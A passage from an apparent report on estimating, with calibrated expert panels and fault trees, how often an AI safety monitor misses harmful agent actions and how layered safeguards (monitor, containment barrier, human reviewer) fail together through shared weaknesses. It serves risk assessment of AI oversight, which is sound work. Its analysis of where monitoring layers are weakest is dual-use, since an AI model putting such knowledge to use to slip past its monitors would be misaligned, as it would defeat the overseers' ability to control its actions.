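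A manager who considers false reassurance about the monitor the worst mistake may prefer a wider range with better calibration to a narrow one, and multiplying the two scores ignores that preference. The split also favours narrow ranges, because two test questions provide little information about calibration but a good deal about width. When Colson and Cooke held back half the seeds, performance weighting scored higher in only 22 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 1.3. That comparison has its own problem, because the weights were based on fewer questions.

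Performance weighting is least reliable when a panel has no good experts. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) describes a study of fistula, a medical condition, in which all eight experts scored poorly. He set the weights using one or two of the study's ten seed questions and tested them on all ten. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 trials, perhaps because an expert who had been lucky on one or two questions was given most of the weight and then did badly on the others.

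If the manager wants only a best guess, averaging the experts' full distributions instead of their medians matters more than weighting the experts. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without weights. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging them with unequal weights. Weighting the experts therefore reduced the error by only a little over a tenth.

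Cooke devised the Classical Model and is an author of all these validation studies. But the data are public, and other researchers have used them to argue against him.

### Clemen's objections

In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights do better on new questions. Colson and Cooke report that he removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the others and tested them on the removed one. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time.

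Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because it gives more weight to the experts who did badly on the missing question. He illustrates this with two experts who say that a coin has an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. Suppose the analyst weights them by how well they predicted past tosses, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. They get equal weights, and their combined probability of heads is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combined probability of heads rises to

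0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The combination then gives only a 32% chance to the tail the analyst removed. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head, and over ten tosses the penalties multiply to a factor of about 100.

The example is a special case, because the two experts did equally well. If the coin had landed heads eight times in ten, the first expert would have nearly all the weight whichever toss the analyst removed, and the penalty would almost disappear. The bias is therefore largest when there is little to gain from weighting. Cooke's other example, a study of how pollution spreads in the atmosphere, is more worrying for his own method. One expert had 77% of the weight with all 23 seeds included, but removing a single seed could lower that to 41% or raise it to 100%. An analyst should therefore report how the answer changes when she leaves out each seed in turn.

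Clemen and other critics also pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might score better by misstating her beliefs. Cooke answers that the combined score, with its cut-off, is proper over a large enough set of questions. He strongly opposes the usual alternative of giving each answer a Brier or similar score and adding up the results.

Cooke supports this with two imaginary weather forecasters, who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as she says. For the second, it never rains when he gives a chance below 50% and always rains when he gives one above. His probabilities are badly wrong, but he scores 0.84 and she scores 0.67 on a version of the Brier score where higher is better.

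This is less damaging to the Brier score than it looks, because the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could make excellent use of his forecasts. But a manager who receives only one estimate of the monitor's miss probability can't see a pattern and must take the number as it stands, so Cooke is right to care about calibration here. His defence of the scoring rule is weaker, because its guarantee of honesty applies to large sets of questions, and ten seeds are too few to rely on it.

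### Does skill on the seeds carry over?

Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, raised a more basic doubt about whether a good score on the seed questions is any reason to trust someone on the target question. According to Rae and Alexander's summary of their argument, seed scores depend largely on skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who knows little about the subject but is well calibrated could therefore outscore a specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. Bolger and Rowe saw no reason to think that this advantage would carry over to the target question.

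Cooke replied that the weights are meant to pick out well-calibrated people, whether or not their best guesses are the most accurate, and that he saw no reason why calibration would not carry over. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a response to Bolger and Rowe's paper of the same title, Cooke (2015) added that they had not used the public data on expert performance.

Those data do show that good performance carries over from some seeds to others. To test whether experts' scores differed only by luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the panel's answers to each seed at random, so that each "scrambled" expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels would score about the same as the scrambled ones. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in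 95% of its scrambled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

None of this shows that performance carries over from seeds to targets, and there is evidence that it doesn't carry over to every subject. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge seeds, such as the population of Venice, because experts' scores on them don't predict how well they do on questions in their own field. A person's calibration can therefore differ between subjects, and Cooke's reply to Bolger and Rowe holds only if the seeds are close enough to the target. The analyst has to argue for that case by case, because an expert who judges the failure rates of water pumps well may not judge a monitor's failure rate well.

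### How many seeds are enough?

Cooke calculated how well different numbers of seed questions distinguish three kinds of expert: one who is perfectly calibrated, one who is mildly overconfident, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and one who is severely overconfident, whose 90% ranges contain it 60% of the time. Overconfidence this severe is common, since McKenzie and colleagues found that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time.

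With five seeds, the severely overconfident expert has a 36% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 24% chance of outscoring the calibrated one. With ten seeds, these chances are 54% and 14%. His average score doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are 17 seeds, and Cooke suggests using about 20 to reliably distinguish him from a good expert. Ten are enough if his estimates are also heavily biased in one direction. Even 50 seeds can't distinguish the mildly overconfident expert from the calibrated one.

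Ten seed questions are therefore enough to identify the worst experts on a panel, but not to rank the better ones. If two experts assessing the monitor have calibration scores of 0.3 and 0.6, the manager has no good reason to give the second twice the weight of the first, though the formula does so if they are equally informative.

### Seeds that move together

These calculations assume that the seeds are independent, and often they aren't. In one study that Calleo examined, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. An unexpected worldwide surge would push the true values above many experts' 95% quantiles in several regions at once. Even a calibrated expert will occasionally miss such a surge, but the formula counts that one miss as several separate failures.

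In the extreme case, ten perfectly correlated seeds amount to one question asked ten times, so all ten true values land in the same bin. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would then get a calibration score of about 0.001 if that is a middle bin, or practically zero if it is an outer bin.

Calleo simulated milder versions of this with perfectly calibrated experts. About 5% of them should score below 0.05, and 3% did when there were ten independent seeds. With the strongest dependence in the simulations, 14% scored below 0.05 on ten seeds, 57% on 50 and 68% on 100. Adding seeds with a common cause makes the problem worse because the formula counts each one as independent evidence.

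Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of seeds N in the formula with an effective number, N/δ. The "design effect" δ is 1 for independent seeds and larger for dependent ones. Software for the Classical Model has long had a setting that does the same thing, but analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value. If A and B's ten seeds carried only as much information as five independent ones, A's score would rise from 0.31 to 0.62 and B's from 0.0001 to 0.014. B's share of the weight before any cut-off would rise from 0.1% to about 7%.

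Calleo estimated the effective number of seeds for three published studies whose seeds covered similar quantities in different regions and periods. Two were about political violence and terrorism, and the third was about oil and economic growth. They had 21, 18 and 20 seeds, which gave as much information as about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These estimates depend on how the analyst models the links between seeds, and other reasonable choices gave values from about 8 to 15. This uncertainty is hard to avoid because, when most of the true values are higher than an expert predicted, a single set of answers can't show whether she tends to guess low or one unexpected event raised many of the values together.

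Whether an expert passes can depend on the choice of model. In the terrorism study, one expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 under Calleo's main assumptions, but ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 under others. Results for whole panels were more stable. All 15 experts whom Calleo analysed in the political violence study had scored below 0.001, and after the correction only one came close to 0.05. Calleo also reanalysed 45 studies with 453 experts, 75% of whom had scored below 0.05. If all the seeds carried only half their apparent information, 53% would still score below 0.05. Dependent seeds may therefore explain some of the low scores, but most would remain.

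Dependence between seed questions also weakens the evidence that performance weighting works on new questions. If related seeds fall on both sides of a random split, an expert who happened to guess their common cause correctly will do well on both sides. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split. The shuffling test may have the same weakness, since that expert would look consistently good.

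Correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores penalize every expert too much, but they penalize experts who really are miscalibrated the most. Dropping the cut-off made much more difference. On new questions, weighted combinations without a cut-off had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weighting to 1% worse. Without the cut-off, the score is no longer proper even in the long run. That drawback seems acceptable for the monitor, because removing one expert could change the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more.

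Choosing good seeds is harder than correcting the scores afterwards. To meet Bolger and Rowe's objection, the analyst needs questions that closely resemble the target, but the answers to such questions are also likely to share a cause. Ten questions about how one AI agent behaves would be highly relevant to the monitor. If the agent proved more capable than anyone expected, all ten answers could surprise the experts at once. Calleo suggests recording what the seeds have in common when designing the study, and reporting their effective number alongside the actual number.

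## What seed questions would suit an AI safeguard?

The obvious seed questions for the monitor are yes-or-no questions about other rare failures, such as whether a given safeguard will miss a given attempt. They resemble the target question, but an analyst would need hundreds of them because each one provides so little information about the experts.

Suppose such failures happen 0.1% of the time. One expert says 0.1% on every question and another says 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the first expert loses ln(0.001/0.01), or −2.303, relative to the second whenever a failure happens, and gains ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, whenever one doesn't. Her average gain per question is

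0.001 × (−2.303) + 0.999 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.00674

Added up over many independent questions, this gain is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under her forecasts than under the other expert's. A ratio of 20 is a fairly modest standard of evidence. To reach its logarithm on average, the analyst needs

ln 20 / 0.00674 ≈ 2.996 / 0.00674 ≈ 445 questions

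Even then, the result depends on luck. There is a 64% chance that none of the 445 failures happens, in which case the ratio is 56 in favour of the better expert. If one happens, the ratio drops below 6. If two or more happen, which has a 7% chance, the evidence favours the worse expert. Smaller probabilities require far more questions. Separating 0.001% from 0.01% when the truth is 0.001% would take about 45,000.

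Seismologists also struggle to tell good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared a correct forecast of 0.1% with one a third as high, over 10,000 outcomes. They declared a winner only when the difference was statistically clear. The correct forecast won 30% of the time under the logarithmic score and 21% under the Brier score. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive.

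Mixing rare events with easier questions can hide the skill the analyst is looking for. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better, a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips scores about 0.1, and so appears better.

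### Asking for counts

A question about a count combines thousands of yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the analyst asks how many of 10,000 staged actions a monitor missed. An expert who thinks the miss rate is 0.1% expects about 10, and one who thinks it is 1% expects about 100, so the actual count is enough to tell which of them was closer. But this tests only one belief, and the more accurate expert may simply have known that monitor well. To find out whether an expert's ranges deserve trust in general, the analyst needs to ask the expert for quantiles on counts from several different sources.

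Quantiles make every seed more revealing, because the true value can fall in any of four bins. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, with 20% of true values in each outer bin and 30% in each middle one. The average evidence of this fault per question is

2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.311

About ten questions therefore give a likelihood ratio of 20. But these questions test for overconfidence, and an expert can pass without having judged a failure rate as low as the monitor's.

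The analyst should ask experts for a range for each count, not only a best guess. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' point forecasts vary widely and that some of their errors are enormous. Ranges at least show which experts knew they might be that far off. If the ranges are given as quantiles, they can be scored with proper scoring rules for quantiles, which *Forecasting* (2020) credits to a 2009 paper by Jose and Winkler. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds quantitative forecasts in the middle of the range more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events.

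Hanea and Nane (2021) argue in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target question, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The target question here is how many attempts in a million the monitor would miss, so the answers to the seed questions should be counts too.

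The counts also have to be large enough. Hanea and Nane warn that experts judging a very small percentage may put their 5% quantile at zero, and the true value can't fall below that. A good monitor will probably miss none of 3,000 staged actions, so asking experts how many it missed would create this problem, but asking about a million actions would not. For a workshop that lasts at least a day and has no more than 35 target questions, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, up from the eight to ten that analysts traditionally used.

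### A trial that 77 forecasters predicted

The nearest real example is a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with biology laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in the field, ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

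The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
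| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the furthest off, though they presumably knew the most about the work. The trial's planners also did poorly, assuming 18.8% and 40.4% when they chose its size.

Only nine people completed the tasks, so the results are uncertain. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, as the median forecaster said, there would still have been a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people, so that forecast may have been right. Chance can't plausibly explain the error in the forecast of 27% with language models. If that rate had been correct, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only 0.4%.

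The ranking of the groups is less certain. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, and the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the resamples. None of their direct tests of one group against the rest reached statistical significance, and the sample included only 17 virologists.

It also depends on what the analyst scores. The virologists' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, and the superforecasters' by a factor of 2. The observed ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were closer on this measure. But Hong and colleagues' 95% range for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both predictions and the overall forecasters' 2.25. The trial was large enough to expose bad forecasts of the success rates but too small to provide much evidence about who best predicted the models' effect.

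The trial's two seed questions provide little more information than one would, because their answers share a cause. The tasks as a whole proved harder than most people expected, which made both forecasts too high. Adding more groups with different models would not have helped much, because the tasks and the kind of participant would have been the same.

### What the forecasters did with the answer

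The survey also had something like a target question. Forecasters gave the probability that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial's result had surprised most of them, but a small change was reasonable because a novice's success in a laboratory is only one of many things that affect the risk of an outbreak. When the institute asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%. The answers were also closer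 together in the second round, though nobody can tell how much of that came from the evidence and how much from seeing others' forecasts.

Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people whose quantile estimates scored best on 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Their median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18% in the first survey and 0.10% in the second. The middle half of their first-survey answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Selecting the best forecasters moved the estimate by less than a factor of two and left most of the disagreement in place.

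### Where to find seeds for the monitor

Colson and Cooke suggest looking for seed questions in forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subgroups of existing data. An AI developer has plenty of all three. The table gives a rough judgement of four possible sources.

| Source | Relevance | Independence | Secrecy | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | High if they compare tests with real use | Fair across developers, poor within one | Insiders may know the answers | Within months |
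| Held-back staged tests | High, but only for the kinds of action staged | Poor | Good if few people have seen them | With each new version |
| Incident counts | Moderate | Poor | Good for future counts | Within a year or so |
| Failures of safeguards in other fields | Low to moderate | Good | Good for obscure records | Slowly |

**Evaluation results** are most useful when a rate measured before a model's release can be paired with the rate measured afterwards. In OpenAI's comparison of predicted and measured rates of misbehaviour, for instance, one prediction was too low by a factor of 21. An analyst could give experts the first rate and ask them to estimate the second. Judging the monitor requires the same extrapolation from staged tests to real use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that evaluation results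 don't translate cleanly into real-world risk. These seeds would test whether anyone on the panel can estimate one from the other.

A seed question has to specify exactly what was measured. In the same month as the Active Site results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models helped novices substantially with biology problems on a computer. If an expert had been asked only whether models "help novices with biology", the same answer could have been right about one study and wrong about the other.

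New trials are a slow and expensive way to get such seeds. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. An old result can still be used to check whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, but it is a weaker test of whether she understands the current models.

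**Held-back staged tests** come closest to the target question, but the seeds have to come from monitors that sometimes fail. This monitor caught all 3,000 staged actions. If the analyst divides them into ten groups and asks how many the monitor missed in each, every answer is zero, and the expert who is most optimistic about everything will look best.

Hanea and Nane describe a similar difficulty with a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and another parasite in the same oyster. For the monitor, the equivalent questions would be how many harmful actions it missed when it reviewed an earlier agent, and how many a different monitor missed when it reviewed the current agent. The analyst could also ask how many harmless actions in a million set off a false alarm. That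 figure is large enough to measure in real use, while the miss rate usually isn't. But someone who predicts false alarms well may not predict misses well.

Most of these answers would depend on how capable the agent is, so they would be far from independent. Keeping the answers secret from the experts is also hard, because the people who know the monitor best have often seen the test results. Hanea and Nane would also bar anyone who helped write the seed questions from answering them. They want a facilitator present while the experts work if the answers already exist, and they want analysts to publish all the questions afterwards. A developer may reasonably wait to publish until it has replaced the monitor, because detection rates for each kind of action would show where the monitor was weak.

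**Incident counts** have the advantage that nobody can know next year's figure. They are a poor guide to a miss probability, because a count rises with the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. They are better suited to the manager's other question of how often agents attempt harm. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures, and that records often give too little detail to show what part an AI system played. An expert who predicts a database's count accurately may be good mainly at predicting what gets reported. One widely publicised incident can also prompt people to report others, so counts from different databases may jump at the same time.

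The analyst should draw up a list of safeguards before finding out which of them failed, and build the seeds from that list. Well-known failures have the best documentation, but using only those can distort the experts' scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if an analyst judges forecasts only on the extreme events that happened, even the most skilful forecasters can look bad, and someone who always predicts disaster looks good.

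**Safeguards in other fields** are the only source here likely to offer many measured failure rates near one in 10,000. Industrial operators repeatedly test shutdown valves and alarms and record the failures. Companies that filter malicious software or fraudulent payments handle huge numbers of cases, and their opponents adapt, as people trying to misuse an AI system would. The records come from unrelated organisations, so a single surprise is unlikely to affect them all.

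But an AI specialist may know nothing about valves, so a reliability engineer on the same panel would earn more weight for knowledge that has little to do with the monitor. Hanea and Nane say that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to a neighbouring field. Computer security is probably close enough to AI safeguards to be worth using, while industrial equipment is better for practice questions on expressing very small rates.

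No single source of seeds is good enough, so a reasonable set might have about 20 from a mix of sources. Half would be pairs of test and real-use results from several developers, and the rest would be divided between other monitors and computer security. Only two or three would depend on the same model. The manager should agree that the questions are a fair test before anyone answers them because, as Colson and Cooke point out, people who don't think the seeds are relevant will reject the weights based on them.

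### What a good score would show

An expert who did well on such a set would show that she can put well-calibrated ranges on measured failure rates, and perhaps that she can judge how much results change between tests and real use. That is a good reason to trust her range for how often the monitor misses familiar kinds of action more than the range of someone who did badly.

It is much less clear that this makes her a better judge of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at the 38 of 172 questions in its 2022 tournament that had known answers by then, and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risks. Giving the more accurate forecasters more weight would therefore have done little to settle the argument, much as in the outbreak survey. They may still be better at judging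 those risks, but this can't be checked yet because the long-term answers are unknown.

The same tournament shows the risk of using only one kind of seed question. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. In the Active Site trial, the superforecasters came closest. They had expected less of AI than the experts did in both cases, which made them less accurate on the benchmarks but more accurate on the laboratory trial. A set of only benchmark questions would therefore have favoured the experts, and a set of only laboratory trials would have favoured the superforecasters, without necessarily showing which group had better judgment. The institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely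 events that didn't happen.

Seed questions about familiar actions can't help estimate the chance of a failure that no test included. Suppose two experts give identical answers to every seed question, but one puts the chance that the monitor has a serious blind spot at 10% and the other at 30%. The seed results are equally probable under both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many of these questions the analyst adds. Yet uncertainty about a blind spot can outweigh everything else in the estimate, as it did with the newly certified airliners.

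The analyst can test that doubt more directly, because a 10% or 30% chance is not a small probability. She could list safeguards that had passed every test before release and ask whether anyone found a serious failure in each one within a year. If the true share is 30%, about 20 independent cases would give a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the expert who said 30%. If it is 10%, about 26 cases would give the same ratio in favour of the expert who said 10%. Collecting that many cases is manageable, and the answers bear on the part of the estimate that matters most. She would still have to find 20 or so safeguards with good records and decide whether they are similar enough to the monitor. Some safeguards with no reported failure may also have had one that nobody noticed.

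## What happens when the estimate is split into parts?

An expert who can't say how likely a catastrophe is may still have a good idea how often agents attempt harm, how often a monitor goes offline and how well a barrier confines an agent. Engineers therefore use an event tree or a fault tree to split one small probability into several larger ones, then ask experts about each and combine the answers.

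An event tree starts with something that sets events in motion, then branches according to whether each safeguard layer works. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful attempts a year and the monitor misses 0.1% of them. A barrier fails to contain 10% of the actions that the monitor missed, and 20% of the actions that get past both cause serious harm. Multiplying along that branch gives the expected number of serious harms a year:

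1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

This is one serious harm every 50 years. Each probability has to take account of what has already happened. The barrier's failure rate must be the rate for attempts that the monitor missed, which may be the hardest to stop. If the barrier fails on 10% of all attempts but on half of those that the monitor misses, the estimate rises to one every ten years.

A fault tree starts with the failure and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. For example, a harmful action takes effect if the monitor misses it AND the barrier fails. The monitor misses it if it classifies the action as safe OR is offline OR raises the alarm too late. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. If the probabilities are small, she can add them at an OR gate.

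### Are the parts easier to judge?

Splitting an estimate lets each specialist answer the part they know, and data may exist for some parts. It may also spare people from thinking about extreme numbers. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong tested splitting with 280 people and ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then multiplied.

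For the six quantities in the millions or billions, splitting the estimate cut the median error from a factor of about 27 to about 8. Direct estimates of yearly car accidents in the United States were typically off by a factor of 93, while split estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.9. MacGregor and Armstrong call the overall gain roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the median errors gives a gain of about three.

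Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. Direct estimates of yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States were wrong by a factor of 5, and split estimates by a factor of 47. People were as unsure about each component as about the total, so multiplying the components compounded their errors. Splitting also makes estimates worse when the errors all go in the same direction. If an expert understates the miss probability of each of three layers by a factor of three, the product is 27 times too low.

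MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to cause similar difficulties, but they tested only quantities, and there is less evidence on probabilities. In the two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by judging the probability with and without some related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But when researchers in another experiment assembled forecasts of combined events from parts, the forecasts were no better calibrated.

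People often estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of every step it requires. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found little evidence that this improves yes-or-no forecasts. According to a 2006 survey of forecasting research quoted in the review, splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or so numerous that people tire. The review also cites critics who argue that multiplying steps consistently gives answers that are too low.

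Splitting the path to a disaster into many steps could easily make the disaster look too unlikely, if people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of happening, given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 60%. Someone who says 80% for each step will get about 11%.

The layout of a tree also affects people's answers. In the experiment about cars that fail to start, people gave too small a share to causes missing from the list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) adds that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car less likely to fail to start. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind but still didn't fully correct for what was missing. According to *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and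 Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012), presenting one branch as two also made people think it more important. If two analysts draw the monitor's tree separately, each can check what the other left out and how much the layout changes the experts' answers.

### Layers that fail together

Even perfect estimates of the parts can give a badly wrong total if the analyst assumes that the parts are independent. Suppose a developer has three layers: the monitor, the barrier and a person who reviews the agent's logs. Against unfamiliar kinds of attempt, each misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of these attempts. Now add a 2% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three:

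0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The estimate is now 2.1%, 21 times as high as before. Making each layer ten times better would lower it only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a shared weakness would lower it to 1.1%.

In a fault tree, the shared weakness appears under all three layers. An analyst who didn't notice the repetition would treat the layers' failures as independent, give each an 11.8% chance, multiply the three figures and get 0.16%.

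Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they are independent, and a one in ten chance if they always fail together. To see which case is closer to reality, they compared seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to be safe with seven general conditions in which such techniques might fail. Three easily adopted techniques, which all train a model on feedback, shared five of the seven failure conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way.

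Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning, not experiment, and describe them as exploratory. The comparison doesn't include probabilities for any of the conditions, so it can't supply the 2%, but it gives a panel a list of shared weaknesses to consider before multiplying probabilities.

### The beta-factor method

Engineers call a single cause that defeats several layers a common-cause failure. To estimate its probability, they often use the beta-factor method, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. The method assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that defeat all the others too. If three identical components each fail with probability Q, then

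P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q at 10%, a β of 1% doubles the answer from 0.1% to 0.2%. A β of 10% gives 1.1%, and a β of 20% gives 2.1%, almost the same as in the example above.

Because β is a ratio, an engineer can borrow it from records of similar equipment even if she has never seen her own components fail together. She first has to decide which components to group. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), components in a group usually have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI safeguards, an analyst might ask whether the same team built the layers, and whether the layers rely on the same model or training data or run on the same machines.

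AI developers have published no comparable records of layers failing together, so β would be another judgement. The method also suits identical pumps better than a monitor and a barrier with very different miss probabilities. If the monitor misses 0.1% of attempts and the barrier misses 10%, it isn't clear which figure to multiply by β. But the probability that both miss can't be more than 0.1%, however strongly they depend on each other, so an analyst who trusts the figure for her best layer can use it as an upper limit for both missing.

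### Why Butler and Finelli rejected independence

Aircraft designers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program, then letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their 1993 paper, worked out what this would achieve. With three versions, the system fails if at least two are wrong at once. If each fails with probability p and they are independent, the probability of this is

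3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million per run and the program runs once a second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%, so nearly all the apparent safety comes from that assumption.

The assumption of independence is reasonable when hardware fails physically. Engineers can put computers in separate cases with separate power supplies and shield them from their surroundings. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams may make the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

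Butler and Finelli also argued that testing can't show that extremely reliable programs fail independently, though experiments can show that unreliable ones don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A team could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If it then assumed independence, it would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

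Layers that each miss one attempt in ten are much easier to check. If the developer staged 3,000 attempts of a kind that defeated all three layers 2% of the time, it would see about 60 joint failures. But it would have to test every layer on every attempt, including those another layer had already caught, because testing each layer on a different set of attempts wouldn't show whether the layers fail together. Even joint tests can't reveal a weakness that only an untested kind of attempt would exploit.

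### Asking experts about dependence

For untested kinds of attempt, the analyst has to ask the experts how the layers depend on one another. One way is to ask for each layer's performance after the others have failed:

> Of 100 unfamiliar attempts that the monitor missed, how many would also get past the barrier? Of 100 that got past both, how many would the reviewer overlook?

If the monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar attempts and the expert answers 40 and 50, the chance that all three layers fail is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. She can check her answers by reversing the order of the layers. Because the barrier also misses 10% of unfamiliar attempts, the monitor should miss 40 of every 100 that get past the barrier. If she says 15 instead, she needs to reconsider her answers, because 40 implies that the monitor and the barrier both fail on 4% of unfamiliar attempts, while 15 implies 1.5%.

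The analyst can also ask directly for the probability of a common-cause failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this method for a system with a complex main channel and a backup so simple that it may have no faults at all. The assessor gives C, the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels. She also gives P_A, the probability that the main channel fails for its own reasons, and P_B, the probability that the backup is imperfect. The method cautiously assumes that an imperfect backup always fails when the main channel does:

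P(system fails) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

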